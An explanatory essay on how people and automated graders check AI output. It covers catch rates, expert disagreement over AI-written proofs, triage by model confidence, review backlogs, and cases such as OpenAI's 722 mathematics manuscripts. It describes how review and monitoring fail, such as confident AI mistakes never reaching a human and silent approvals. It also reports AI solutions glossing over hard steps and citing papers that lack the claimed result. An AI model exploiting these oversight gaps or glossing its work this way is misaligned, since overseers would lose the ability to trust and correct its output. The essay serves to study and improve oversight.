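The reviewer's catch rate falls by more than half, even though she is just as careful and just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If 5% of answers are wrong before review, her stricter standard reduces that to about 4%, whereas her old standard would have raised it to about 16%, mostly by changing correct answers to wrong ones.

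A catch rate from an experiment in which half the answers are wrong therefore can't simply go into the formula for an office where 1% are wrong. The false alarm rate would change as well. If the reviewer starts to skim because she hasn't found an error for a week, she will miss errors she would have recognised at once on a careful reading.

Telling reviewers that missing an error is very serious should make them more willing to flag errors again, though they will also raise more false alarms. It won't help much with skimming.

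### When experts disagree about what is wrong

Whoever plants an error knows the right answer, but experts may disagree about whether a real answer contains an error. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems unpublished research problems, shows how much such disagreement can matter.

The FirstProof organisers didn't grade answers to the first batch of ten problems, released in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, the agent that had attempted the Erdős problems, tried all ten. Experts judged six of its answers "publishable after minor revisions", according to InfoQ (2026). The evaluation wasn't independent, as *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a limited study by the team behind the agent, with help from other experts within Google.

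*RMA* (2026), which describes another mathematical agent, later had at least three experts judge the solutions to each problem without knowing which system had produced them. A first-batch solution counted as correct only if every expert accepted it, and as incorrect only if every expert rejected it. All other first-batch solutions were inconclusive.

Suppose seven experts read a proof, and five accept it while two reject it. The proof counts as correct under a majority vote and inconclusive under the rule in *RMA*. An organisation that asked only one of the seven, picked at random, would have a 29% chance of getting a rejection. That 29% is the catch rate if the proof is wrong and the false alarm rate if it is right. Counting votes can't settle which it is, but the two dissenters can point to the step they object to, and then everyone can examine it.

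Requiring unanimity has a problem too, because the result depends on how many experts vote. If each expert independently has a 90% chance of accepting a correct proof, three experts will all accept it 73% of the time, but seven will only 48% of the time.

First Proof did its own grading for its second batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 referees assessed 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three specialists read each solution, which was labeled with a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. They graded it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution received one of the top two grades. Some referees had to ask the editors how to tell adjacent grades apart.

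The referees' reports also help explain why reviewers miss errors in long answers. The AI solutions often worked through routine steps in detail and hurried past the hardest ones, sometimes with the words "standard arguments". Some cited papers that didn't contain the result in question. A reader who has checked three pages of correct algebra is inclined to trust the fourth. The disagreement over Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 1051 concerned one of these hurried steps, so a reviewer with an hour to spare should probably spend it on the briefest parts of the answer.

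Experts also disagree when they grade claims other than proofs. For *HERA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that takes measurements on quantum devices, two experts graded the same 212 items from the agent's claims. They gave exactly the same grade to 64.8% of the items that both considered verifiable. The researchers had predicted at least 70%. If the first expert's grades were treated as correct, the second expert would be wrong on about a third of these items.

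Many of these disagreements were about how to grade a fault that both experts had noticed. In one case, both thought the data too poor for the curve the agent had fitted to it, but the first expert marked the item wrong and the second marked it partly correct. A more worrying disagreement bears on missing inputs. The second expert ruled 51 items unverifiable from the material available, but the first had marked 32 of them correct.

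Agreeing on the standard beforehand would remove some of these differences. Where differences remain, the way an organisation combines verdicts can matter as much as how many reviewers it hires. Suppose three reviewers each catch a third of errors, independently of one another. A majority vote would catch only 26% of errors, fewer than one reviewer alone. Reopening an answer whenever any reviewer objects would catch 70%. If each reviewer also wrongly objects to 2% of correct answers, this rule would reopen about 6% of them, which does little harm as long as reopened answers are checked again rather than changed automatically. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller.

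### Deciding before seeing the answer

People often suggest that reviewers form their own opinion before reading the model's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which this reduced people's over-reliance on AI. A more recent trial with doctors had less encouraging results.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own answer first and could then revise it. In both groups, the AI also compared the doctor's opinion with its own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis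 and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

The trial planted no errors, so it doesn't show that judging first is useless for catching them. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely was likely to raise their scores. The doctors who judged first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases after seeing the AI's view, and made them worse in 8%. The 8% would presumably be higher with a less accurate model.

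The method was also flawed, because when doctors went first, the AI received their answers and seems to have copied from them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% of those where the AI had gone first. Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency, so a reviewer who judges first should keep her answer out of the prompt.

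A warning can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

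The trial tested both measures together, so the test score may have contributed nothing. The trial's errors were probably also easier to flag with the lights than ChatGPT's own mistakes would be. Other models are likely to detect an error that a researcher has written into an otherwise sound recommendation, but they may make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

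Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied what a reviewer should see. Their research is part of what the company calls amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, even those that outperform people at the task. DeepMind had already warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that a persuasive explanation might lead people to always defer to the AI.

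Paid online workers, not experts, judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this material. The comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure, and it was right about only 60.5% of them.

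Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, was the only one of nine kinds of help that clearly improved their overall accuracy. When the fact-checker was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When the fact-checker was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy (64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance).

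People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" neither helped nor hurt. Some participants may have ignored the arguments.

In a later round, the same pool of workers had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, was a poor choice in both rounds, and in the later one it made workers less accurate than people with no help. Experts may resemble these practised workers more than the beginners, so a page of quotations may not help a lawyer.

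For the canteen contract, showing evidence would mean giving the lawyer clause 14.2 and a list of the documents searched, without an answer. She could check the interpretation against the clause. The amendment couldn't be quoted because nobody had retrieved it, but its absence from the list might lead her to ask where it was.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people and the AI fact-checker could divide the work. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. They accepted the verdict if confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people.

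| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 uncertain sentences they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences gave about 30 more correct verdicts than using the AI's. This is unusual, because adding people to a more accurate AI often gives worse results than using the AI alone.

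The figures are probably a little high. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, although every cut-off across a fairly wide range beat the AI alone. The result in the last row also came from a later round than the unaided result, and some of the same people took part in both, so practice may explain part of the difference. In a third round, where people worked without help, the combined accuracy was 90.3%.

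A more serious limit is that the method never sends the AI's confident mistakes to a person. The AI's accuracy implies that it made about 236 mistakes, of which only about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were confident mistakes. Even if people had judged every uncertain sentence perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

Missing inputs are especially likely to produce confident mistakes. If the model is given the canteen contract without its amendment, all 50 runs may well answer "sixty days", and a system that measures confidence by agreement would accept the answer without review.

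### Testing the reviewers

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their normal work. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The reviewers should know that the tests happen but not which answers are tests, and someone has to keep a list of the planted errors so that none reaches a client.

Test errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, if the low-prevalence effect holds for text, but the medical trials didn't test this. Using test errors is easier to justify as a way to measure reviewers than to improve them.

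Measuring the catch rate takes fewer tests than measuring the false alarm rate. If reviewers correct 24 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points. If they wrongly change 10 of 500 answers known to be right, the false alarm rate is 2%, plus or minus a little over one point. Even after 500 answers, the firm from the earlier table would know only that its break-even error rate is between about 1% and 5%.

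The planted errors should resemble the errors that actually occur. Changing "ninety" to "nineteen" in a finished answer tests whether the reviewer compares the answer with the contract. To test whether she notices a missing input, the firm has to remove the amendment from a copy of the file, have the model answer from what remains, and give her the answer with the incomplete file. The doctors in the diagnosis trials could have caught the planted errors from the case descriptions. A lawyer tested this way would have to realise that the file is incomplete, so her catch rate is likely to be lower.

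## Can expert review keep up with the volume of answers?

Reviewers can catch errors only in answers they have time to read. If an insurance company's model wrote 10,000 replies to customers a day and a person spent four minutes checking each one, the checking would take about 667 hours a day. A reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day could check 90 replies, so the company would need 112 reviewers.

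The review queue grows for as long as more replies arrive than the reviewers can check. Suppose 10,000 replies arrive each working day and 100 reviewers can check only 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 join the queue. After 20 working days the queue holds 20,000 replies, and a new one waits a little over two working days. After 250 working days it holds 250,000, and the wait is nearly 28 working days.

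A team with just enough reviewers for the usual volume can still fall behind. The full team of 112 can check 10,080 replies a day, only 80 more than usually arrive. If 12,000 arrive on one busy day, the team needs 24 working days to clear the excess. With ten more reviewers, it would need just over one day.

Few managers would let a queue reach 250,000. If they can't hire, they will probably send some replies unchecked or press the reviewers to work faster. The team of 100 could keep up by spending 3.6 minutes on each reply instead of four. If the volume then doubled, they would have 1.8 minutes per reply, and the company could still report that a person had checked every one.

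### When reviewing a model's work saves time

Review can also take so long that the expert would do better to ignore the model. Let h be the time the expert needs to do a task by hand, r the time she needs to review the model's attempt, and p the share of attempts that are usable. If she does the task herself whenever the attempt is unusable, her average time per task is:

r + (1 − p)h

This is less than h when

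r < p × h

The model's running time is usually short enough to ignore. If a task takes 120 minutes by hand and half of the model's attempts are usable, using the model saves time only if reviewing each attempt takes less than 60 minutes.

| | Quick review | Slow review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing every attempt | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Redoing half of the tasks | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Average time per task | 90 minutes | 130 minutes |
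| Compared with working by hand | 30 minutes saved | 10 minutes lost |

The expert can sometimes repair an unusable attempt instead of starting again. If the repair takes 60 minutes, the slow review takes 100 minutes on average and saves 20.

The formula also holds only if she recognises every unusable attempt. Suppose the slow reviewer catches only a third of them, like the doctors who checked drafted replies to patients. She then redoes one task in six, which adds an average of 20 minutes per task, and her total falls to 90 minutes. A manager who measures only time will conclude that the model saves half an hour per task, although a third of the finished work is now wrong.

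### What GDPval's experts would have saved

Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. On the public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess an attempt. By these averages, trying a model first saves time if more than about 27% of its attempts succeed.

The table shows how many times as fast as an unaided expert each approach would be. A figure below 1 means the approach would be slower. An attempt counts as a success only if the graders preferred it to a human expert's work.

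| Model | Success rate | Use the answer unchecked | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who checked that work would have finished only 1.12 times as fast as one working without the model. With GPT-4o, the expert would have taken longer than without it.

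The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think this is unfair to the models, because an expert would improve her instructions after each failure. But the assumption is too generous when an input is missing. A model that wasn't given the amendment to the canteen contract could wrongly write "sixty days" on every attempt, and a reviewer who kept asking for new attempts would never finish.

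The standard for success is also stricter than most offices need. When other experts examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only the bad or catastrophic work, at most about 18% of all tasks, she would work roughly twice as fast with GPT-5 as without it.

About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The calculation doesn't include the consequences of missing such a mistake. It also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend checking a human's work, which makes the models look worse by comparison.

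### Searching for missing inputs takes longer

GDPval's reviewers had a full request and the necessary files, so they didn't have to find out whether a document was missing. Someone who does a job by hand often discovers such gaps while collecting the papers and asking colleagues about them. A reviewer who receives a finished answer and a folder has to search for them separately, which raises r.

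Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand, including 45 minutes to collect and confirm the inputs. A reviewer who trusts the folder of inputs needs 30 minutes to check an answer, but one who repeats the search needs 75. If she then rejects the answer, she can reuse what she found and finish the task in another 75 minutes. If half of the answers are usable, she spends 112.5 minutes per task on average and saves 7.5 minutes, while the reviewer who trusts the folder saves 30.

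If g is the time spent gathering inputs and r is the rest of the review, using the model pays when

r < p(h − g)

The model can save time only on the work that remains after the search. The search may also lower p by revealing that some answers that looked usable relied on an incomplete folder. If only 40% of the answers turn out to be usable, the average time returns to 120 minutes and the model saves no time.

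A reviewer who skips the search saves more time on paper, but only by leaving out the check that would have found the amendment.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

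Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
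| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed, but each person wrote comments on barely more reviews while the work doubled. The share of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests must have risen about ninefold.

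Code changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The labelled changes might have been harder, so AI may not have caused the whole delay.

The company's overall merge times improved because more changes bypassed careful review, some through automatic approval, so they could easily mislead a manager. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging, and this figure then fell. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

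The records didn't show the feared rise in faulty code. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Reverts count only faults someone has found. If a developer never learned that a customer needed invoices in two currencies, the code could run for months before anyone undid it.

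This company gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so its output probably grew more than most firms' would. AI use also didn't cause all of the growth. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers' main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain per developer. But reviewers had to handle the full increase, including the part AI didn't cause.

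### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

Mathematics has fewer available reviewers because only a handful of people may understand a particular problem. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness is hard to establish for such research problems without expert review. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model.

OpenAI has released 722 AI-written math manuscripts with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 groups of problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that roughly 4,000 problems were attempted and that an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. First Proof's second batch used 30 referees for 39 solutions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. Related manuscripts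 can share a referee, so the true number might be lower, but finding even half as many suitable specialists would be difficult.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts mean that at least 2.4% of the total had faults. The true share could be higher, since nobody could have read the rest closely in a day.

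Accounts differ about who found the errors in OpenAI's math papers. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found them in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, says experts found them.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried most about the results without a Lean proof. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings. The other checking reported so far is mainly by individual mathematicians reading papers on problems they know.

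Bad writing raises r even when the mathematics is right, and some mathematicians gave up on reading the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University had a similar reaction to some of the texts, although another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

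OpenAI handled its next three results, announced on 26 October, differently. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams will coordinate the checking of that result. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are unusually well placed to notice whether the proof addresses it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists has another of the results, a 1,147-page proof about quantum theory, and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This seems a much better way to use experts, but each proof requires several leading specialists.

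### How Bolzano narrowed down 3,800 attempts

A smaller project shows how far screening can reduce the number of answers experts need to review. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system in which several copies of a language model attempt a proof at once. Another copy criticises the attempts and keeps shared notes for the next round. The team ran the system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers, without human guidance on individual problems.

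Before the system attempted a problem, AI agents extracted the problem from its paper, collected the definitions it needed, and searched the literature to see whether someone had already solved it. This screening reduced the risk of the errors that spoiled many answers in the Erdős study. After the attempt, a model checked the output for substantial claims, whether or not the system had reported success. It compared promising claims with the original question and looked for gaps in the proofs.

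Some claims then went through a further audit, in which a model had to confirm that the question was really posed in the paper and that the proof was substantially correct. The model used the extracted version of the problem only as a hint and checked the paper's own text. People inspected the selected results, and the team sent solutions to the source papers' authors.

| Source of the problems | Attempts | Flagged as promising | Reported as solved |
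|---|---|---|---|
| New papers in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | about 90 |
| Papers at STOC 2026, a leading computer science conference | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier computer science conferences | 900 | 57 | about 40 |
| A combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | about 80 |
| Total | 3,800 | 485 | about 214 |

The screening cut the number of outputs that needed human attention by 87%. In the last column, the STOC figure counts only the four results that the team had checked carefully and the source papers' authors had confirmed. For two of those, the authors reviewed the main idea but not the full proof. The other three figures are estimates that rely partly on a model's judgement, although feedback from authors suggests they are reasonable.

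About one flagged result in ten held up by the strict count, and nearly one in two by the looser counts. Some of the 37 other STOC candidates may also be right. Until somebody checks them, the difference between the two rates reflects the amount of checking more than the quality of the answers.

Nobody systematically reviewed the 3,315 outputs that the screening didn't flag, so we don't know how many good results it discarded. Zámečník and colleagues say the remaining bottleneck is assessing correctness, scope and novelty. Sending each result to the person who posed the question spreads the work across many people who know what they meant to ask, but it depends on busy researchers agreeing to read unsolicited proofs.

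### Will better models and cheaper checking end the shortage?

Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that AI produces text faster than people can read it, so academic publishing will end up with AI both writing and reviewing papers. He thinks universities and journals should plan for that now.

There is good evidence that some checking is getting faster. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. For one of the results announced in late October, the model completed the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*. No group of human referees could check a major proof that quickly.

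AI reviewers also find real faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers didn't, 81.8% were correct. At the software company, too, AI tools took over much of the reviewing without a visible rise in reverts.

Better models also help, because they raise p. In GDPval's calculation, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 turned a loss of time into a saving, and newer models should do better. But p can't exceed 1, and reviewing each answer still takes r, so an expert who checks every answer can speed up by at most a factor of h / r. With GPT-5's running time and GDPval's review time, a model that never failed would make her about 3.6 times as fast. To go faster than that, she has to review more quickly or leave some answers unreviewed.

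How much faster an expert can review depends on what she is checking. Lean can replace a line-by-line reading of a proof, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that Lean doesn't show that the proof solves the intended problem. People still have to look, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of that proof didn't match the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, so the error is probably not fatal, but someone who read only the paper would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

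AI reviewers have a similar limit. Three of them together identified 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. Their comments also overlapped far more than those of human reviewers, so adding AI reviewers brings fewer new points. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after an AI conference piloted AI reviews, 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, while 49.4% thought they had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

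When answers become easier to produce, the review queue can grow even if checking also becomes easier. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. The people who post them often can't check the work themselves, so someone else has to do all of the review.

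The shortage will probably ease first where software can check most of what matters, as it can for a correctly stated theorem. Software can't check a contract this way, but the catering firm can speed up its reviewers by keeping better records. If reviewers have to call three offices to find out whether a contract has been amended, they must repeat those calls for every answer about it. Attaching a current list of amendments to each contract would let them find out in a minute, and the firm could also give the model that list before it answers.

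## How can organisations review less without missing serious errors?

An organisation that can't review every answer has to decide which ones its experts see. *Triage* means choosing answers by risk, by the model's confidence or by disagreement between models, rather than in the order they arrive.

In an invented example, a firm's model writes 10,000 answers a month, and 200 of them are wrong. The firm's experts have time to review 1,000. A filter flags 1,000 answers, including 140 of the wrong ones. The experts catch 80% of the wrong answers they review and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones.

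| | Filter picks the 1,000 | Random 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among them | 140 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 112 | 16 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 17 | 20 |
| Wrong answers left in all 10,000 | 105 | 204 |

Experts remove nearly half of the errors when they use the filter, but the same experts add a few when they work the same hours without it. The filter gives them more errors to find and fewer correct answers to change by mistake. It may also keep them more alert, because one in seven flagged answers is wrong.

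The experts never saw 60 of the 200 original errors because the filter passed the answers containing them, and they missed another 28 in the answers they reviewed. More careful experts could reduce only the 28. The firm doesn't know either number. Its records show 112 corrections, all to flagged answers, so the filter looks perfect. To estimate how many errors the filter let through, somebody has to check a random sample of the answers it passed.

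If the firm moves 100 of its 1,000 monthly reviews from flagged to unflagged answers, it gives up about 11 corrections and will probably find one error at most. It still needs to check some unflagged answers, because the filter can get worse without anybody noticing, for instance when the firm changes its model or takes on a new kind of contract.

A filter that selects answers only by their chance of error will also send experts the wrong cases. An answer with a 30% chance of a £500 mistake has an expected cost of £150. A notice to end the canteen contract, with a 2% chance of a £90,000 mistake, has an expected cost of £1,800 and should go to an expert first. For a few kinds of answer, the simplest rule is to have an expert read every one.

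### Using confidence and disagreement

Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, used the confidence of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, to decide which cases needed human review. The models rated the clarifying questions that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous, and each reported a confidence score with its rating. The system accepted the majority rating if the average confidence was high and the four scores were close together. Otherwise, it passed the case to a person. The researchers set both cut-offs on a tenth of the data and applied them to the rest.

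Across five rating tasks, the filter cut human effort by 24% to 45%, and the researchers describe the quality as comparable to full human rating. However, they only simulated the human review. They gave each flagged case the rating that crowdworkers had given it earlier. Because that rating also counted as the correct answer, no flagged case could be scored as wrong.

This makes the filter look more accurate in the overall results than it was. In the task with the 45% saving, about 77% of the final ratings matched the crowdworkers'. All the mismatches must have come from ratings that the system accepted without review, so roughly half of those were wrong. Most were off by only one point on a five-point scale, the task was subjective, and the models are old. Still, a firm that heard only about the 45% saving would badly misjudge the filter's accuracy.

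The filter also measured disagreement by comparing the models' confidence scores instead of their ratings, so it would detect no disagreement if two models were 90% sure of one rating and two were 90% sure of another. A firm should compare the answers themselves, preferably from models made by different companies, since Wu and colleagues' mixed teams did better than models from a single company.

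Confidence and agreement are unlikely to reveal a missing input, so a firm could add a filter that checks the inputs. For example, it could flag any answer about a contract if the model received no list of amendments. These studies didn't test such a filter, but it would be cheap and would target errors that the other filters tend to miss.

### A filter with a statistical guarantee

A cut-off that worked on past cases may do worse on new ones, because its earlier success may have been partly luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method that accounts for this. An automated grader compares two answers and predicts which one most people would prefer, but gives no verdict when its confidence is too low.

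The user chooses α, the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. The method then looks for a confidence threshold λ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(grader agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The researchers set the threshold λ using a few hundred cases that people had already judged. They started with λ very high, so that the grader judged only the cases where its confidence was highest, and counted its disagreements with people. From this count they calculated an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. As long as the limit stayed below α, they lowered λ a little and repeated the calculation. Because they used this upper limit instead of the observed rate, a lucky set of cases is unlikely to make λ too low.

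The grader imitates several human judges, using examples of their past choices. Its confidence is how much these imitations agree. If a cheap model's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger one. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the grader gives no verdict, and an organisation could send the case to a person.

In a test on real chatbot conversations, the researchers set a target of 85% agreement with people and set δ at 10%. The system judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random repetitions. When GPT-4 had to judge every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. When the researchers chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone, it met the target in only 54% of repetitions.

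The guarantee holds only if the cases people judged are a random sample of the same kind of cases the grader will later assess. If a firm sets the threshold on catering contracts and then uses the grader on office leases, the guarantee no longer applies. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the old and new answers came from different models, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a threshold set on catering contracts would work for leases.

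The guarantee has other limits. It covers only the cases that the grader judges, which excludes 37% of those in the chatbot test. It is also an average, so agreement could be 85% overall but much lower on a rare and important kind of case. And it concerns agreement with people, who may have been missing the same input as the model.

### Fitting an automated grader to an expert

Before using a grader for any of an expert's work, developers need to compare its marks with the expert's. An expert marks a sample of answers as good or bad, and the developers try several versions of the grader on the same sample and keep the one that best matches the expert's marks. Overall agreement is a poor measure of that match, because if 2% of answers are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 98% of the time. The developers need to measure separately the share of bad answers the grader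 catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool for this, EvalGen, built for software developers. A model suggests criteria for a good answer and writes several possible checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for an automated grader. Meanwhile, the user marks answers with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best matches those marks, provided it doesn't fail too many answers the user approved.

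The researchers tested EvalGen on two sets of answers, using 16 marked answers from each to choose the checks. On a medical task, the chosen checks caught 33% of the bad answers and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad answers but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. Graders based on newer models should do better, but a firm still has to test them on marked answers that weren't used to choose the grader.

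Experts can also change how they mark answers as they work. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build software with language models use EvalGen to judge lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. Two participants at first rejected any list containing something that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those made up mostly of proper nouns. Another, who had to rethink whether the model should be allowed to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

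People need criteria to mark answers, but they work out some of those criteria by marking. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. One participant twice gave a bad mark to an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A grader fitted to such marks would learn a standard the participant no longer held.

Experts should re-mark the answers they marked early once their criteria have settled. They should also write down why each criterion changed, because the marks alone can't show the reason. An expert who starts accepting "most" instead of "all" may be sensibly correcting a rule that was too strict, or may simply have become used to the model's mistakes.

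### What automated graders miss

A grader that recognises a bad answer may still misidentify what went wrong. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) gave models 297 faulty answers from 12 datasets, along with the original requests and reference answers, and asked them to name the most important problem with each faulty answer. The strongest models matched a human annotator's explanation about two thirds of the time. Across datasets, GPT-4o's match rate ranged from 94% for turning pizza orders into code to 19% for questions from a lifestyle forum.

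The models tended to oversimplify unexpected problems, including ambiguous requests. One biomedical question had two reasonable readings. The answer addressed one and the reference answer addressed the other, so both were right. GPT-4o flagged only the missing term "Leishmania species". A team that relied on this feedback would mistakenly try to improve the model instead of asking the user what the question meant.

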